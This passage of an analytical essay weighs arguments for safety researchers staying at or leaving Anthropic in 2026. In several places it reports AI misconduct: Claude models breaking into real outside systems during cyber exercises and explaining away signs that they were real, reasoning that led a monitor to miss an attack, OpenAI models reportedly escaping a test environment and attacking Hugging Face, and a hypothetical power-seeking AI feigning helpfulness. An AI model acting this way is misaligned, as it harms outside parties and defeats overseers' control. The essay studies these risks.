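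This plan is more modest than the checklist, and more candid. Bowman wrote that it largely gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety, and that he proposed it because competition and weak regulation meant developers could not count on having time for anything else. He also conceded that aligning a human-level model might be very slow and expensive, in which case the plan would succeed only if competitors and regulators left developers enough time.

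### Olah on not knowing how hard the problem is

Bowman aimed the bumpers mainly at worlds where alignment is difficult but achievable. Olah, the head of interpretability research, has written about not knowing how difficult it will be. In a Twitter thread in June 2023, he drew a scale of difficulty that ran from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo moon programme, to P versus NP, a notoriously hard problem in computer science, and then to impossible. He thought people should spread their probability along such a scale rather than commit to one detailed story about how AI will turn out.

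On this view, safety research gradually makes harder scenarios survivable. If alignment is easy, existing methods are nearly enough, and misuse and economic disruption matter more. If it is moderately hard, better methods could decide the outcome. If it is very hard, nobody will solve it soon, and researchers can do the most good by finding strong evidence of that so that people change course. Olah warned that the worst situations may look a lot like the best ones. He wrote that he was very concerned about safety but did not want to exaggerate his pessimism to make people act.

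Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, has explained why the two extremes could look alike. A patient AI that wanted power might do best by being helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Hubinger used Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. He judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones.

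Olah's scale helps explain why someone unsure of the difficulty would study the insides of models, since behaviour alone may not separate an easy world from a hard one. It also suggests why he would benefit from working at a frontier company, because this research requires a lot of computing power and access to a model's weights. Outsiders can study models with published weights, but they can't look inside the strongest closed models unless a company lets them. In 2023 his team took apart a tiny single-layer model. By May 2024 they had applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling, and found millions of internal patterns, some of them connected with deception, flattery or insecure code. When they strengthened a pattern, the model's behaviour changed.

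That argument supports access, though, and a company can give access to people it doesn't employ. It also assumes that interpretability will succeed. Bowman called interpretability one of Anthropic's main distinguishing bets. Greenblatt gave it less than a 10% chance of cutting risk tenfold compared with simpler methods, and less than a 20% chance of cutting it threefold. If making AI safe turns out to be at the hard end of the scale, Olah's research, like Hubinger's, helps only if other people act on the warning. A faster race also does the most damage in that case, because nobody will have a solution when the dangerous systems arrive.

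### Karnofsky on skills and the race

Karnofsky has argued for the assumption that Bowman left open, that safety-minded people do not shorten the time available by joining the race. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, the foundation Carlsmith later left, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that this made him far from neutral. It also meant he had less to lose by joining, because nobody would have seen him as independent anywhere else.

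Karnofsky argues, in part, that AI safety work has changed. It used to need theorists who could invent their own research questions, or people willing to spend years persuading others that the problem existed. Now there are well-defined projects with feedback, and he listed 39 of them. Researchers can train a model to deceive and test ways of detecting the deception. Security specialists can stop someone from planting secret loyalties in a model during training. Lawyers, policy specialists and operations staff can help too. This makes a safety career realistic for many more people, but it isn't a reason to choose Anthropic over other employers. Karnofsky said that outside groups were doing amazing work and that not everyone should join the company.

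Karnofsky's case for Anthropic itself overlaps with Carlsmith's, since both think a frontier company is well placed to publish evidence about the strongest models. Karnofsky also argued that such a company can attract recruits by being responsible, which pushes rivals to be responsible too, and can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy. He compared these measures to campaigns that persuaded food companies to buy cage-free eggs, which improved many hens' lives, though not enough to make them good. Dario Amodei similarly argued, in the October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz published, that this "race to the top" is much more effective when the company leading it is at the frontier.

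Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten, and he would like progress to be slower. But like Carlsmith, he denied that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because too many developers don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He thought that if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly because fewer talented people would work on capabilities, and the remaining companies would be delighted.

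When Wiblin asked whether rivals might also feel less pressure if Anthropic dropped out, Karnofsky said that the loss of staff would be most of the effect. This is the weakest part of his argument. In the same interview he said that many people thought Anthropic had the best models in the world, which makes it harder to believe that its products do little to speed up its rivals. He may still be right that the others would race without Anthropic, though perhaps more slowly.

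Karnofsky's hope also depends on a limited period before superintelligence arrives when AI can work on safety. He thought even a few months with AI at roughly human level could yield "millions of person-years" of that work. Bowman's second chapter covers the same period, and using it requires AI systems that people can trust with the work.

### The checklist against the evidence of 2026

Anthropic has attempted some of Bowman's items. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practised writing something close to a safety case. They had Hubinger and a colleague review it inside the company and METR review it from outside. They concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of their own was very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for this kind of risk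 from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic thought it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown. If they did, it thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm, so its confidence came mainly from the first judgment. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light, and Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which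 would remove the review's main reason for thinking the risk low.

In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Bowman's second chapter may therefore be starting before Anthropic has finished the first.

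The same work exposed a conflict between two of Bowman's items, since he wanted outsiders to judge safety cases but also wanted the company to keep its research discoveries secret. When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it. Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims were still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence.

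The bumpers also faced a hard test when Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents, published on 9 September 2026, found that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. Audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. In the worst incident, one type of monitor would have missed the attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. Interpretability gave only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state.

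Several of Anthropic's other safeguards would have caught that attack, and the company had switched off its usual cyber protections for the exercises. As Bowman's plan recommends, it also looked for causes, added tests and improved its training. In a simulated repeat, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model that did so most often. But Anthropic found no single root cause, so it can't be sure it has fixed the underlying problem, and it was cautious about how well the simulated results would carry over to the real world. It gave the difficulty of such testing as one reason for supporting a coordinated slowdown in frontier development, which would give safety research time to keep up.

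## What stayers and leavers said in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not keep its models safe, even if its rivals did not pause. The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy recommends strict standards for the whole industry but no longer commits Anthropic to meeting them alone.

Dario Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. A commentator on LessWrong, possibly with some irony, made the argument at more length in *anthropic has solved alignment*. Anthropic had hoped that its pledge would lead rivals to make similar ones. They didn't, so the pledge held back only Anthropic, and a company that pauses alone gets overtaken by less careful ones. That may be true, but a promise to pause alone only matters when rivals keep going, so anyone who valued the promise valued it for this situation.

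The change matters most to people who took a job at Anthropic partly because of the pledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher saw a 20% chance that the company would one day build a model it couldn't make safe, and trusted the pledge enough to think it 90% likely to stop if that happened. She would have seen a 2% chance of Anthropic going ahead with an unsafe model. If she now has only the leaders' judgement to rely on, and thinks they are 50% likely to stop, that chance rises to 10%. She may still want the job, but the risk is five times what she accepted. Carlsmith, who had announced his move three months before the rewrite, was less exposed to the change because he already thought that nobody should rely much on voluntary policies.

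By July many employees were asking for help from outside their companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts the number of signatories at more than 1,100. He adds that they included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and that the signatories wanted the US government to support the effort. Shortly before the letter, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment.

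A researcher could sign this letter and keep working at Anthropic without contradiction, because a slowdown that covers every company puts none at a disadvantage. Executives could sign it without giving anything up for the same reason.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, Pacific time, in a seven-post thread on X. He wasn't a safety researcher. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that estimates of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months. He therefore had little time to learn how the company made decisions.

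Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff, unlike OpenAI's, had absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He said that executives who used measured language with the press expressed fear in private. He thought no private company should start the final stage of AI development, and suggested that the solution might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

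Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". At the time, the company was reportedly weeks away from going public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

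Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, and Nolan points out that it is close to one from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. But the survey question had no deadline, while Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, so he is considerably more worried than those respondents.

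Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing models, also posted a thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers keep going despite the risk because of "commercial incentives" and a belief that they are racing against less responsible companies. He said that employees are generally more worried the more senior they are. According to Nolan, Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align their systems, only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

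Coxon, who had just quit Anthropic, attributed its behaviour to a sincere but dangerous belief about its rivals. Marks, who still worked there, gave a less flattering account of the industry, putting money first among the motives of AI developers in general.

Neither reply offers much defence of staying. Hubinger's only point in Anthropic's favour was that it was trying its best, and he didn't repeat his 2023 argument for high-variance bets. Marks was explaining why companies continue, not why he does. Stanciuc took Hubinger's reply as a sign that Hubinger finds the argument from competition good enough to keep working there. Hubinger didn't write that, though it is a natural guess about someone who stays.

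News reports also counted Joe Benton among the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, because he called the thread "broadly accurate", but Benton had already left the company. That leaves Hubinger and Marks as the two named insiders, and their confirmation probably mattered more than the resignation. Paddo argues that a resignation is one person's claim, but becomes a disclosure when the head of alignment endorses it and attaches a number. Coxon had been at Anthropic too briefly for his warning alone to convince people of what its senior staff thought.

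Coxon's thread drew more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew about 6 million. Lichtenberg warns against treating the difference as evidence that Coxon was right. He cites research on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Public opinion had also turned against data centres earlier in the year, so more people were ready to listen.

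Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he had published a day earlier, said that pacing AI development did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, so the two men agreed about the danger but not the remedy. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That now looks too harsh, since even a critical former employee has credited Anthropic with delaying its next big training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

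### Why Benton and Zarkesh left

Benton is the more relevant source on safety research, because he did it at Anthropic, with Hubinger as his manager. He says Hubinger is sincere in what he says about extinction and was working on the problem long before there was money in language models. He describes many of his former colleagues as terrified. They think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but also that they may be taking part in enormous harm by continuing.

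He doesn't accept that these are the only options. He thinks that just holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that people can build the technical tools to do it. But political will and legal protection are missing. Companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could be sued under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from coordinating in ways that reduce competition.

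Benton doubts that the political will can develop while the public can't see what happens inside the companies. A company could lose control of its systems, or let them start improving themselves very rapidly, without anyone outside knowing. So he moved to METR to help show that outside checks are possible. He also wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and have their safety policies independently assessed against minimum standards.

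Benton's argument is about where he can do the most good, and he does not ask his old colleagues to follow him. It would be awkward for him to ask, because an outside evaluator needs people inside who will hand over evidence and explain it. METR has already had to publish an assessment from which Anthropic removed most of the informative evidence. Benton's plan works best if the law requires companies to cooperate, because otherwise he depends on the goodwill of the companies he is checking.

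Shaya Zarkesh makes a more fundamental criticism, that good intentions can themselves speed up a race. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before writing his account, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better. Zarkesh (2026) begins *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* by granting that the founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people.

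Zarkesh argues that this altruism makes it easier for staff to compromise on safety. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, an altruist has a strong reason to keep it ahead. Staff then have an altruistic reason, as well as a commercial one, to oppose any safety measure that might lose Anthropic its lead. He was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would make a decision that might put it behind.

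He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He cites the lost pause pledge as an example of safety policy giving way to competition. He also cites Anthropic's reversal of its decision to end zero data retention, under which it keeps no record of a customer's exchanges with its models.

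The same reasoning gives Anthropic a motive to think badly of its rivals. If OpenAI were nearly as responsible, Anthropic would have much less reason to race against it. Zarkesh believes this motive has made the company too hostile to its competitors and to China, and has hampered cooperation. He thinks individuals are prone to motivated reasoning too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He says he didn't recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

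Part of this is testable. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic's staff should trust OpenAI less than equally well-informed people with no stake in either company do. They should also find fault more often with proposals for slowing down that would end Anthropic's lead than with proposals that would preserve it. Nobody seems to have made these comparisons. Zarkesh's own change of mind doesn't settle the question, because he spent the three months after leaving talking to employees of other AI companies, safety specialists and journalists, who have biases too. OpenAI's staff, for example, have reason to describe their employer favourably.

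A self-serving belief can also be true. Benton, who has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic now, says OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more severe than anything Anthropic's models have done. But he thinks the difference is partly luck, which makes it a poor reason to believe that Anthropic has an altruistic duty to win.

Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation and its decision to let outside evaluators work within the company. He thinks it is in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops, but worries that it won't trust its rivals enough to reach an agreement. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which companies normally keep secret. He takes this as a gesture of good faith and a possible basis for a shared limit on the pace of progress.

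He concedes that such a limit might favour OpenAI and that the losses are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. An Anthropic employee could reject the proposal for either reason, and might not be able to tell whether the competitive objection or the technical one had persuaded them.

### Bengio's call to leave

In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asked safety-minded staff at every frontier company to quit. *Bengio* (2026), an open letter published by the news site Transformer, was addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argued that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with releasing the next model. He also rejected the claim that one company or country must win the race to build advanced AI because the others would be worse,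 since he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

He based much of his appeal on his own history. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. After ChatGPT arrived, he could no longer believe this, and he now works on reducing the risks.

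The parallel with Anthropic's safety researchers is imperfect because Bengio protected himself by doubting the danger, while Hubinger and Marks have publicly said it is real. If a wish to keep their jobs is shaping their reasoning, they must be relying on a different comforting belief, such as Zarkesh's example that their own company has to stay ahead. Bengio's experience does show that a brilliant and well-meaning scientist can deceive himself for years about the value of his work, but it can't show who is doing so now.

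Bengio grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has a stake in whether researchers leave, because he was recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He is therefore offering researchers somewhere to go, which people who call for resignations often don't do. But LawZero would have to succeed before the frontier companies build something dangerous, and he says it is short of time and people.

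Coxon told *Time* that those who stayed worked in an atmosphere "of almost resignation." They had accepted that the race was happening and thought they could only keep their heads down and make their own part of it as safe as possible. If this is accurate, some stayers have no theory of how Anthropic improves the world and have only concluded that leaving wouldn't help.

### The case for staying

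Amodei defended the company later in October, in a reply to another critic, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, the end of the pause pledge and a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Amodei answered with his own list, which included support for California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

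Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic lost a lot through these actions, though he thinks circumstances forced it to act in several cases. Amodei also admitted that the company could have handled some of the episodes on Calvin's list better. In one of them, Anthropic sent Congress a letter blaming its models' break-ins on a configuration error rather than on the models' goals, and later walked it back.

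A pseudonymous critic offers a fuller set of points in Anthropic's favour. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, describes the company as racing to build the strongest AI it can control, then pausing to spend its lead on alignment research, and finally gambling on a "pivotal act", meaning one decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 calls this strategy "deeply flawed" but first lists six arguments for it:

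- Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and this is one of the few complete plans for getting there.
- The strategy might be the best one available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible.
- People today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power.
- Anthropic's models are less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
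- Anthropic has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would have been.

Hubinger could not use the second argument, because he puts the probability of extinction above 10%. Many people would find the third alarming, whatever they think of Anthropic. The last two are the most useful to a safety researcher, since she can help develop practices that rivals copy and produce the evidence the company takes to governments. They also don't depend on Anthropic winning the race.

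The plan requires a lead, and CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Karnofsky had hoped for at least a few months of safety research by AI systems. If CA23 is right, a company that paused to do that research would lose first place within a month. It would then face the same choice Anthropic faced in February, when it decided not to promise to pause alone.

The best argument for an individual safety researcher to stay doesn't depend on any of this. If she is better than her replacement would be at finding the next model's faults, and honest about what she finds, her leaving makes that model more dangerous. Coxon's resignation doesn't count against this argument, because he worked on making models more capable and his leaving removed no safety work. Benton's does to some extent, because he had a safety job and judged that he could do more from outside.

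Other critics wanted more from the company itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res, argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence must do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

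### What divides them, and who is missing

Hubinger, Marks, Benton and Coxon all think AI could kill everyone, and all except Hubinger, whose reply was brief, say companies keep building it because of competition. There is also wide agreement on slowing down, at least if everyone does it. They disagree about whether people inside a company can change what it does when safety is expensive. Coxon saw colleagues who had given up on having that influence. Benton thinks the incentives have to change first, and that this requires outside pressure. Zarkesh thinks insiders could still make a great difference if they questioned some of the beliefs that brought them there.

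The delayed training run could support either the stayers or the leavers. If safety staff persuaded the leaders to delay it, that is a strong reason to stay. If the leaders acted because of the hacking incidents, the July letter and 100 million views of a resignation thread, then outside pressure was the main cause. Both may have mattered, since the letter came from insiders and the thread gained much of its force from them. An insider's account of who argued for the delay and what changed the leaders' minds would be better evidence of the value of staying than any statement of motives.

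Neither group is a fair sample of Anthropic's safety researchers. Among the leavers, Coxon and Zarkesh weren't safety researchers, though Mrinank Sharma was on the safeguards team. He resigned in February, warning that "the world is in peril". People who leave for ordinary reasons rarely publish essays about leaving, and Zarkesh says that few people leave.

The stayers who spoke are just as unusual. Hubinger and Marks lead teams, so they could speak bluntly at less risk than a new recruit, and each chose to reply to a thread he largely agreed with. A colleague who thought Coxon was exaggerating had less reason to join in, because disagreeing would have looked like defending his own shares. Marks's remark that senior staff worry more is his impression of people he knows, and nobody has published a survey of the rest. Researchers who lose faith in the company also tend to leave, so the longer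 a group has stayed, the weaker its confidence is as evidence that staying was a good idea.
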